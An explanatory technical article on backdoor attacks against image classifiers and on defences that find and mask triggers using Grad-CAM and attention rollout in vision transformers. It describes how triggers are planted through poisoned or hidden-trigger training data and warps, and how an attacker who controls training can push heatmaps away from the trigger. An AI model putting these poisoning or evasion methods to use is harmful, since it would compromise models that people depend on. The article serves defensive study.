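# Finding and masking backdoor triggers in vision transformers with attention maps

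## Backdoors, vision transformers and attention maps

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training. It activates when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as expected, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. One defence is therefore to search each incoming image for the trigger. Vision transformers, a family of image classifiers that process a picture as a grid of small squares, make this search easier because they compute attention weights, which often show which part of the picture determined the classification.

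In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues pasted a small square of blurred colours onto a photograph of an electric locomotive. A backdoored vision transformer classified the altered photograph as a tiger beetle. They then computed a map of the regions that had contributed most to that classification and painted a black square over the strongest region, which contained the coloured square. With that region covered, the model classified the photograph as an electric locomotive.

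In this example, tiger beetle is the target class, the class that the attacker wants the model to predict when it sees the trigger. Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without a trigger. The attacker needs a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because users normally test a model before relying on it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the earliest backdoor attack of this kind, assumes a user who accepts a model only if it reaches some minimum accuracy on images the attacker has never had access to. Its backdoored classifier of handwritten digits would have passed such a test, because its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a model trained without the backdoor.

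Papers measure attack success rates in slightly different ways. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition and counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. Other researchers count every prediction. Some put the trigger on images of all classes, while Subramanya and colleagues put it on images of a single source class and averaged over ten pairs of source and target. Success rates vary greatly between pairs. The preprint of that work, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), reports a rate of 84% for making a model classify locomotives as tiger beetles and 32% for can openers as cockatoos, with the same model and method. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with only 50 validation images per class, so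 one image changes a pair's rate by two percentage points.

A backdoor attacker picks a pattern freely and trains the model to respond to it. An adversarial patch, by contrast, is a pattern that an attacker computes to exploit existing errors in a model trained without tampering.

### Who plants the backdoor

Some attackers can influence a model only by adding poisoned images to its training data. In the main threat model of Chen and colleagues, the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set, and about 50 images among roughly 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%. This attacker could be an insider on a data-collection team. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) consider an attacker who posts doctored images on the web for others to download.

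Other attackers train the whole model and then deliver or publish it. Gu and colleagues considered customers who pay a cloud service to train a network, or who download a trained one and adapt it to their own task. The attacker can choose the data, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand, as long as the model has the architecture and clean accuracy the customer expects. Adapting the model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on Swedish signs without the trigger and 61.6% on signs with it.

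A victim of poisoning still trains the model, and can change the training procedure so that the model depends less on small image regions. Someone who downloads a trained model can only examine it, retrain it or filter its inputs. A malicious trainer also has more control than a poisoner, who can affect the model's attention only through the images supplied. The trainer can add any training objective, including one that keeps attention away from the trigger. A defence that stops poisoners may therefore fail against a model that such a trainer publishes.

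*Checkerboard* (2026) separates "dirty-label" attacks, which give the doctored images a false label, from "clean-label" attacks, which keep the correct label and are harder to find in an audit of the training data. In a clean-label attack, the model is less likely to learn the trigger because the object in the picture already predicts the label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that attacks relying on false labels tend to stop working once the labels are correct, so the attacker needs an additional technique.

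### Four attacks that serve as tests

In BadNets, an attack by Gu and colleagues, the attacker pastes a fixed, visible pattern onto some training images, relabels them as the target class and trains the model on them along with the clean images. For an image x, a pattern p and a mask m that equals 1 under the pattern and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m, where ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For traffic signs, the pattern was about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the model classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average clean accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons that fired only when the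 trigger was present. Anyone who inspects the training images can see both the patch and the wrong label, which is a serious drawback for an attacker who poisons someone else's dataset but hardly matters to one who trains the model and keeps the data private.

In the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, every poisoned image has its correct label and the trigger never appears in the training set. The attacker takes an image t of the target class and a source image s̃ that already carries the trigger, then searches for a new image z that minimises ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², where f gives the features that a pretrained network computes at an intermediate layer. No pixel value of z may differ from t by more than a small ε (16 on a scale of 0 to 255). The resulting image looks like t to a person, but its features are close to those of s̃, so a model that learns to put z in the target class will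 tend to put triggered source images there as well. The attacker repeats the search with many source images and random trigger positions so that the attack also works on new images.

In their main experiment, the trigger was a 30×30-pixel square on a 224×224-pixel image, under 2% of the area. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and trained a classifier to tell two classes apart. Its accuracy on triggered source images was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a model trained without poison, and its clean accuracy stayed at 98.2%. The same number of images poisoned with BadNets patches lowered accuracy about as much, to 42.4%. The hidden-trigger attack depends on the features staying fixed when the victim trains the model. In a variant that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained one layer and 64.6% when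 the victim retrained three. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final layer of each model, which favours the attacker. They chose the hidden trigger for their localisation experiments because a model trained without any visible trigger should, if anything, associate it less strongly with the target class.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger instead of a patch. It places a 4×4 grid of control points over the image, shifts each point by a small random amount, and interpolates between the points to get a smooth displacement for every pixel. The same displacement is the trigger for all images. The attacker, who has complete control of training, applies the chosen warp to a tenth of the training images and gives them the target label. Another fifth get perturbed versions of the warp and keep their true labels. Without this second group,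 the networks learned stray pixel artefacts instead of the warp, and an existing detector, Neural Cleanse, identified them as backdoored.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the warp succeeded on 99.55% of images, and the network still classified 94.15% of clean images correctly. Forty people who had been told how the attack works misjudged 28.0% of a mixed set of genuine and warped traffic signs, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. Heatmaps of the image regions behind the network's prediction looked like those of a clean model. The attack is weaker when the attacker has less control over training. Subramanya and colleagues added 600 warped images to ImageNet, about 0.05% of the data, and retrained only the final layer of a vision transformer. The success rate was 41.8%, compared with 69.6% for BadNets patches. The data, the architecture and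 the share of poisoned images all differ from the original experiments, so reduced control over training probably explains only part of the drop.

Blended triggers are faint overlays. Chen and colleagues mix a pattern k into an image x as αk + (1 − α)x, using a small α in the poisoned training images to avoid notice and a larger one during the attack. Their patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, and the poisoned images had false labels. With 115 poisoned images, the success rate exceeded 80%. They considered the method awkward to use outside a computer because the attacker has to alter every pixel of the input image. They also tried glasses-shaped patterns that a person could wear. With one pair of sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%.

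The sunglasses, the BadNets patch and the coloured square of the hidden-trigger attack are localised triggers, each confined to one region of the image. WaNet's warp and the blended overlay are distributed triggers, which spread across the whole image.

### From image patches to an attention map

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer by applying an architecture that already dominated language processing to images, with almost no changes. The model cuts an image into square patches. An image of H×W pixels yields HW/P² patches of P×P pixels, so a 224×224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to produce a vector, called the patch's token, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also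 puts an extra token, the CLS token (short for "classification"), in front of the others, which brings the total to 197. The CLS token corresponds to no part of the image.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, devised for translation. From each token the model computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. With one row per token, these make up the matrices Q, K and V, and the result is

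softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is large when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d offsets the tendency of these scores to grow with the length of the vectors; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the training almost no gradient to follow. The softmax function then converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values of all tokens, its own included.

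The attention matrix is A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d). With 197 tokens it has 197 rows and 197 columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to the value of token j. If a token spread its attention evenly, every entry in its row would be 1/197, or about 0.005, so an entry of 0.2 is about forty times the even share.

Each such computation, with its own learned matrices, is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, merges their outputs and passes each token separately through a small two-layer network. It adds the result of each step to the token's previous value, so the token keeps its old content alongside the new. ViT-Base, the model in the locomotive example, is the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for each image.

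After the last layer, the model classifies the image from the CLS token alone. The small two-layer networks never mix tokens, so anything in the patches that affects the answer must reach the CLS token through attention, either directly or through other patches. The CLS token's row of the attention matrix is therefore the one to look at. It has 197 weights. Removing the CLS token's weight on itself leaves 196, one per patch, ordered left to right and top to bottom. Splitting them into rows of 14 gives a 14×14 grid that lines up with the image. The hundredth weight, for example, falls in the eighth row and second column, which covers pixel rows 113 to 128 and pixel columns 17 to 32. An attention map is this grid enlarged to 224×224 and coloured.

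A map from a single head has limits. After the first layer, each token contains information from other patches, so a high weight on it may not refer only to that spot in the image. A high weight also contributes little if the token's value vector is close to zero. For these reasons, researchers usually combine the matrices of all heads and layers. Using a combined map, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that attention on ordinary photographs falls on the regions that matter for the class, typically the object itself.

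### What covering the trigger takes for granted

A defence that covers the most attended region rests on two assumptions. The first is that the trigger receives more attention than the object that would otherwise determine the class. The argument is that a triggered image differs from the original only in the trigger, so the trigger must be responsible for the new answer, and a good map of what produced that answer should peak there. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that attention makes it easy for a trigger to dominate, because a few tokens can take most of the weight. To test this, they replaced the self-attention in a small vision transformer with a fixed learned mixing of patches and trained it from scratch. The success rate of BadNets fell from 69.0% to 54.4%, and that of the hidden-trigger attack fell from 56.2% to 37.4%.

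This is only moderate support. Clean accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%, and WaNet's success rate dropped from 27.4% to 20.4% even though WaNet has no small group of trigger tokens that could dominate. The argument also has a gap, because a trigger can cause the answer without there being a high weight at its position. Its influence can spread to other tokens in early layers and affect the answer through them, and a malicious trainer could encourage this spread.

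The other assumption is that the trigger is small enough to cover without hiding the object. In the 2022 preprint, Subramanya and colleagues say triggers usually cover about 2–5% of the image. Their own 30×30 square is slightly smaller and touches 4, 6 or 9 of the 196 patches, depending on its position. A black square of that size usually leaves enough of a locomotive to recognise. But the defender does not know which images carry a trigger and so has to cover part of every image, and in a clean image the most attended region is likely to be part of the object. The defender must also choose the size of the square in advance, and in their main experiments Subramanya and colleagues made it equal to the trigger. No size would work for a warp or a blended overlay, because a square large enough to remove the trigger would also remove the picture.

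## How saliency maps and attention rollout find a trigger (2018–2021)

Researchers first tried to locate and remove triggers in convolutional networks, which dominated image classification before transformers. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. These networks have no attention weights, so defenders usually use a saliency map to find the region that produced a classification. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of the image by its contribution to the model's output.

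### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built a saliency map from the last convolutional layer, which still has a spatial layout but already responds to meaningful things such as parts of objects. The method starts from the score y that the network gives a class, before the softmax, and from the layer's feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the rate at which y would change with each entry of each map. Averaging those rates over a whole map gives that map a single weight:

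αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where Z is the number of positions in the map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one filter responds to yellow squares and another to fur, and their weights for the class "tiger beetle" are 0.5 and −0.2. If the filters have values of 4 and 0 at a position, its score is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the values are 1 and 5, the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to zero. Positions with negative scores usually belong to another class, and keeping them made localisation worse.

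The map is specific to a class. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covers only the cat. A defender therefore computes the map for the class the network predicted, which on a triggered image is the attacker's target class. The map is also coarse: in VGG-16, a 16-layer network used in several of the studies below, it has 14×14 cells, the same grid as the patches of ViT-Base.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's maps on ordinary objects. They kept every cell above 15% of the maximum, drew a box around the largest connected area and compared it with a hand-drawn box. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, the error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for a map of raw pixel gradients. Part of that error arose because the network misclassified 30.4% of the images. Still, Grad-CAM located objects only roughly, and the early backdoor defences relied on triggers being easier to find than objects.

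### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) used Grad-CAM to pick out a suspicious region of an image, then tested whether that region could change the classification of other images.

A Grad-CAM map of a triggered image often covers the real object as well as the trigger. To separate them, SentiNet splits the image into segments along its edges and textures and classifies each segment. It takes the two classes with the highest confidence, excluding the one predicted for the whole image, computes a Grad-CAM map for each, and subtracts the areas they highlight from the map of the predicted class. In one of the paper's examples, a map for a face recogniser covered both the face and the trigger, and the subtraction removed the face.

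SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspicious class. That count alone could mislead because any large region hides the objects beneath it, so SentiNet also pastes the same shape filled with random noise and records the network's average confidence. A trigger changes many predictions, while noise of the same shape leaves confidence high. A piece of an ordinary object either changes few predictions or is so large that the noise lowers confidence too. The defender needs no examples of attacks, only clean images, to plot both numbers and fit a curve along the upper edge of the points. Any new image that falls too far beyond the curve is flagged.

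Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored networks that other researchers had published. In the first, a face recogniser with a square trigger, 368 of 400 triggered photographs produced the attacker's chosen identity. SentiNet flagged 365 of those 368 and wrongly flagged about 0.3% of clean photographs. The second was Gu and colleagues' stop-sign detector, which had a yellow flower as its trigger. The trigger worked on 134 of 145 signs. SentiNet flagged 114 of those 134 and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the heatmap, which was coarser in this network and cut out regions that included unrelated parts of the sign.

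They also tested attackers who know the method, using adversarial patches against an unmodified VGG-16. They could reproduce a heatmap of their choice by adding noise to the whole image, but noise confined to one region changed the heatmap only near that region. They then optimised patches both to fool the classifier and to keep the heatmap away from at least half of the patch. At the best balance between these goals, the patches achieved both only about 10% of the time. However, partly transparent patches that covered more than about 35% of the image escaped detection and still fooled the network about 90% of the time.

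The 10% figure is encouraging for patches, but it doesn't apply to backdoors, because a malicious trainer can also change the network the defender uses to compute the heatmap.

### Februus

In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) dropped the detection step. Their system removes the most salient region of every image, fills the hole and classifies the result. They had in mind applications such as self-driving cars, which cannot discard a picture of a road sign just because it looks suspicious.

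Februus computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and replaces the highest-scoring area with a plain grey block. The defender sets the amount to remove once for each task, choosing the largest amount that lowers accuracy on held-out clean images by less than 2%. A second network then paints over the block, because removal alone lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. Doan and colleagues trained this network on unlabelled clean images with grey blocks at random places, against two critics that learned to tell real images from repaired ones, one using the whole image and the other only the repaired part.

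Februus was tested on four backdoored convolutional networks, each with a natural-looking trigger such as a flower, a Post-it note or a facial tattoo. Every trigger had a 100% success rate before the defence was applied.

| Task | Attack success rate after Februus | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
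| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

Februus slightly lowers accuracy on clean images of traffic signs. After it processed the German signs, accuracy was higher on triggered images (96.64%) than on clean ones (95.13%), probably because it removes the trigger from a triggered image but part of the sign from a clean one.

Larger triggers made the repair harder. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign image, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. A trigger split into several pieces succeeded 0.32% of the time, little more often than a single one. Februus was less effective against a backdoor that responded to the trigger only on the faces of 50 of the 170 people in the dataset, reducing the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

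Doan and colleagues also tested the attacker whom Chou and colleagues had left out, one who controls the training. For each poisoned image, this attacker adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = classification loss + γ‖L‖²

Here L is the Grad-CAM heatmap, and a larger γ pushes the network harder to keep the heatmap blank. On the Belgian signs, a small γ made little difference to the defence. A large γ lowered the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, and the network's average confidence dropped below 20%, which a defender could easily notice. Doan and colleagues report similar trends when they trained the network to make the heatmap avoid the trigger or be random, but they give no figures. They concede that evasion may be possible, though with drawbacks for the attacker. The experiment covers one dataset, and the designers of the defence also designed the attack, so it is weak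 evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

### How well saliency maps overlap known triggers

A backdoored network is a convenient test for any saliency method because the experimenter knows which pixels caused the classification. For *What Do You See?* (2020), Lin, Lee and Celik trained 36 backdoored networks on ImageNet with triggers of different sizes, positions, colours, shapes and textures, and compared seven saliency methods on 100 test images. They drew a box around the most salient area and measured its intersection over union with the trigger, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The measure is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

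Intersection over union penalises boxes that are too large as well as boxes in the wrong place. A 60×60 box that completely covers a 20×20 trigger scores only 400/3,600, or 0.11, although it would do very well as a mask. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured a recovery rate. They replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original, trigger-free image and counted how often the network then gave the correct class. These are four of their results for Grad-CAM:

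| Network | Trigger | Intersection over union | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60×60, corner | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 20×20, corner | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | 40×40, corner | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| AlexNet | 20×20, random position | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The second and third rows have almost the same overlap but opposite outcomes. In ResNet-50, the salient area was larger than the trigger and contained all of it. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, it was often a small spot inside the trigger, and the remaining trigger pixels could still produce the target class. Lin and colleagues concluded that this makes it difficult to remove triggers with saliency maps, and they cite both SentiNet and Februus. Their recovery rate also overstates what a defender could achieve, because in practice the defender has no clean copy of the image to take pixels from.

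LIME, which classifies many altered copies of an image and fits a simple linear model to the results, had the highest recovery rates. It was best on 14 of the 18 networks that had eight triggers each, but methods of this kind are slow. The slowest of the seven took more than 75 seconds to produce one map for VGG-16, while the whole Februus pipeline took at most 30 milliseconds. The two were timed on different hardware.

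Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, ran a similar comparison with nine methods on backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They measured the share of the trigger's pixels that fell among each map's highest-scoring pixels. Grad-CAM and a related method generally did worse than methods that score individual pixels. More visible triggers were no easier to find, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the network needing to adjust its weights only a little to learn a clear trigger. They also found that replacing the salient pixels lowered the score of the target class more reliably than it restored the score of the true class, so a defence can stop the attack and still misclassify the image.

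These mixed results are hard to reconcile with the near-zero attack success rates that Doan and colleagues report. The results probably differ partly because Februus removes as much of the image as clean accuracy allows, so its mask can cover the trigger even when the map is imprecise. The networks and triggers were also different. How well a map finds triggers depends heavily on the network, and Subramanya and colleagues later found that maps located a hidden trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks.

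### Attention rollout

A defender can inspect a transformer's attention weights, but one layer's weights are hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and found that the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They attributed this to information mixing between tokens, and proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Applied to an image, rollout has four steps.

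1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix Ā.
2. Add the identity matrix and halve the result: Â = ½Ā + ½I.
3. Multiply the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left: R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁.
4. Take the CLS token's row of R, remove the CLS token's own entry, and arrange the rest as a grid.

The identity matrix in step 2 represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its old content. If V holds the tokens' vectors, a simplified attention layer computes V + ĀV, which equals (I + Ā)V. Each row of Ā adds up to 1, so each row of I + Ā adds up to 2, and halving restores the total to 1. *GMAR* (2025) gives a version of rollout without the halving, so every entry doubles once per layer, but the peak stays in the same place.

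Take a model with two layers, a CLS token and two patches. In layer 1 the CLS token gives itself a weight of 0.2, patch 1 a weight of 0.2 and patch 2 a weight of 0.6. Mixing in the identity turns this row into (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). In layer 2 the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the mixed row is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). To keep the arithmetic short, let each patch attend only to itself, so that the patch rows remain (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The CLS row of the product is then

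0.7 × (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.42, 0.17, 0.41)

The map gives patch 1 a score of 0.17 and patch 2 a score of 0.41. Patch 2 contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 through the CLS token in layer 1 and another 0.2 directly in layer 2. In general, rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an input patch to the final CLS token, then adds the products.

Paths can also run through other patches. Suppose patch 1 gets half its content from patch 2 in layer 1, so that its row is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The final row becomes (0.42, 0.12, 0.46). The CLS token's own weights haven't changed, but rollout now assigns patch 2 part of the CLS token's weight on patch 1's position.

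To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema removed the words of a sentence one at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores. It was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer did almost as well as rollout (0.69), but in the third layer its correlation was −0.11. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared attention scores with gradients instead, the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. Their experiments involved no images or backdoors, so they offer only indirect support for using rollout to find triggers.

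### Gradient rollout and the choice of a region

Rollout estimates how much each patch contributes to the CLS token, regardless of which class the model predicts. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) contrasts this with Grad-CAM, whose map depends on the class. Rollout's disregard for the class is a drawback for a defender, because the object and the trigger in a triggered image may both contribute to the CLS token, and only the trigger needs covering.

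Gradient rollout deals with this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight. Negative results are set to zero, and the rest is ordinary rollout. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0 becomes 0, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.4. Subramanya and colleagues used gradient rollout for their maps of vision transformers. Combining attention with class gradients has held up well since. In *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, Sula (2026) counts TransMM, another method of this type, among the strongest for these models.

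To choose one region to cover, Subramanya and colleagues smooth the map by adding up the scores within each window, then cover the window with the highest total. This makes the choice less sensitive to a single high-scoring patch. Suppose the trigger lies within a 2×2 block of patches that each score 0.15, one background patch scores 0.30, and all other patches score zero. The background patch has the highest single score. But a 30×30 window inside the block averages 0.15, while a window over the background patch averages only 0.085 because the patch fills just 256 of its 900 pixels. The method therefore chooses the window over the trigger. It would choose the background window only if the background patch scored above 0.53.

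The patch grid limits how precisely any such map can locate the trigger. A 30×30 trigger covers 1.8% of a 224×224 image, and its left edge can be in any of 195 horizontal positions. The trigger fits within two columns of patches at 39 of these positions and extends into a third at the other 156. The same holds for rows. If every position is equally likely, the trigger touches four patches 4% of the time, six patches 32% of the time and nine patches 64% of the time. Nine patches make up 4.6% of the grid, so the area the trigger touches on the map can be much larger than the trigger.

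Some of those patches contain very little of the trigger. When the trigger spans three columns of patches, it covers the full width of the middle one but only 1 to 13 pixels of each outer one. The map has one score per patch, so it can't show where within a patch the trigger ends. In the worst case, nine patches with equal scores form a bright 48×48 square with the trigger in the middle. A 30×30 window in the corner of that square has the same total score as a window exactly over the trigger, but covers only 21×21 of the trigger's pixels, or 49%. Enlarging the map smoothly usually favours the centre, and the central patch is likely to score highest because the trigger fills it completely. Still, a small error in placement can leave a strip of the trigger exposed, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments such remnants sometimes activated the backdoor.

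### Why the peak can miss the trigger

Averaging over heads can hide one that reacts strongly to the trigger. Suppose one of the 12 heads in a layer of ViT-Base gives a trigger patch a weight of 0.60, and the other 11 give it the even share of about 0.005. The average is 0.055, so a patch of the object that gets 0.08 from every head would score higher, even if the one unusual head determines the classification. *GMAR* makes the general criticism that rollout ignores differences in importance between heads, and uses gradients to correct for them. Taking the maximum over heads instead would bring out the trigger here, but also any patch that gets a high weight from a single irrelevant head.

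Rollout can also introduce errors because it only approximates how information mixes between tokens. It tracks attention weights and ignores what the tokens contain. In every layer, it gives equal weight to the attention output and the token's earlier content, whatever their actual sizes. It also leaves out the small two-layer network after attention, which can amplify some features and suppress others. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads influence and warns against reading it as an exact trace of the model's internal states. If a later step magnifies influence that the trigger has already passed to other patches, rollout may attribute too little influence to the trigger's own position.

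High attention can also fall on patches that have little to do with the class. Large vision transformers sometimes store information about the whole image in patches of plain background, which then draw high attention even when no trigger is present. Some designers add spare tokens, called register tokens, to hold this information instead. *LeGrad* (2025) reports that register tokens often receive high raw attention while the gradient of the class score with respect to that attention is close to zero. Gradient rollout should therefore suppress them. It may well also suppress the background patches that play the same role in models without registers, but the *LeGrad* result concerns the registers themselves. Plain rollout has no such filter, so a defender who uses it may cover a background patch and leave the trigger visible.

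Finally, an attention weight doesn't measure how much a patch affects the prediction. As *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) points out, raw attention depends only on queries and keys, not on the value vectors. Gradients come closer, but they describe the effect of a tiny change in the attention weights, whereas covering a patch is a large change to the image. The direct test is to alter the region and run the model again, as SentiNet does when it pastes a region onto other images. Even that test can fail when the trigger has redundant parts. If either of two patches is enough to produce the target class, covering one doesn't change the prediction, even if the map located it accurately. An attacker can exploit any of these gaps, and researchers have since designed triggers to do so.

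## Blocking the most attended region, at test time and in training (2022–2024)

Subramanya and colleagues tested whether gradient rollout locates triggers well enough to remove them. They released a first version in 2022 and a longer one in 2024 that added a distributed trigger, a second training method and a transformer without self-attention.

### The poisoned networks

The victim in these experiments takes a network that someone else has trained on ImageNet and adapts it, using data to which the attacker has added images. The network's backbone turns an image into a list of features, and a final linear layer turns the features into one score per class. Subramanya and colleagues froze the backbone's weights and trained only the final layer, for ten passes through a dataset with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 600 poisoned images.

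Those 600 images are only 0.05% of the data, but in the hidden-trigger attack they all belong to the target class. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so the poisoned images made up nearly a third of that class. Saha and colleagues had used the same number of poisoned images in a 1,000-class classifier and reached an attack success rate of 49.2%.

The ten pairs of source and target class were the ones Saha and colleagues had drawn at random. Each pair had 50 validation images, so an average over all ten covers 500 triggered photographs. Subramanya and colleagues point out in their preprint that they did not optimise the 30×30 triggers for any particular network.

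They compared seven networks. VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are ordinary convolutional networks. ViT-Base is the standard vision transformer, and CaiT is a deeper one with extra layers at the end that gather information for the classification. PatchConv is a convolutional network that ends in an attention block, whereas most such networks average their features over all positions. ResMLP also works on image patches but has no attention, so rollout cannot produce a map for it, and they left it out of the blocking tests.

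### Classifying every image twice

At test time, the defence has five steps.

1. Classify the image and note the predicted class.
2. Compute a gradient rollout map for that class. (For the three ordinary convolutional networks, Subramanya and colleagues used Grad-CAM.)
3. Add up the scores within each window of the map and find the window with the highest total.
4. Paint a black 30×30 square over that window.
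5. Classify the altered image and use the second answer.

The defender never decides whether the image contains a trigger. Subramanya and colleagues also tested STRIP, a method that does make this decision. It blends the incoming image with 100 random clean images and measures how much the predictions vary. A trigger should keep the prediction fixed on the target class, so low variation suggests a trigger. On ImageNet, the variation for triggered and clean images was too similar in some of the networks to set a useful threshold.

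Blocking needs neither retraining nor clean data. Subramanya and colleagues estimate in their supplement that it doubles the time per image because the network runs twice. The actual increase is probably larger, since gradient rollout also needs a backward pass.

These are the results for the hidden-trigger attack. Overlap is the intersection over union of the black square and the trigger.

| Network | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Overlap |
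|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 0.47 |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 0.66 |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% | 0.27 |
| VGG-16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 0.04 |

Blocking removed between 62% and 73% of the successful attacks on the three networks with attention. It barely reduced successful attacks on the other three, and lowered their clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even ViT-Base was only partly protected. With blocking, it still assigned about one in six triggered images to the target class, while a network trained without poison assigned none.

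When blocking stopped the attack, the model usually classified the image correctly. Blocking raised the share of triggered images that ViT-Base labeled correctly from 21.4% to 66.0%. This gain of 44.6 percentage points nearly matches the 45.0-point fall in attack success. The share rose from 5.8% to 56.8% for CaiT and from 44.8% to 67.0% for PatchConv, gains that were also close to the falls in attack success. These results are better than those Yang and colleagues found in convolutional networks, where replacing the salient pixels often suppressed the target class without restoring the true one.

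Results varied widely around the averages from pair to pair. On ViT-Base, blocking reduced the success rate for locomotives labelled as tiger beetles from 84% to 6%, but for mountain bikes labelled as iPods it fell only from 68% to 30%. The effect on clean images was just as uneven. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell by 2.1 points, but the share of clean unicycles that ViT-Base recognised fell from 92% to 70%, while the share of locomotives rose from 88% to 92%. With 50 photographs per class, some of this variation is chance, but a defender who cares about a few particular classes still can't rely on the overall figure.

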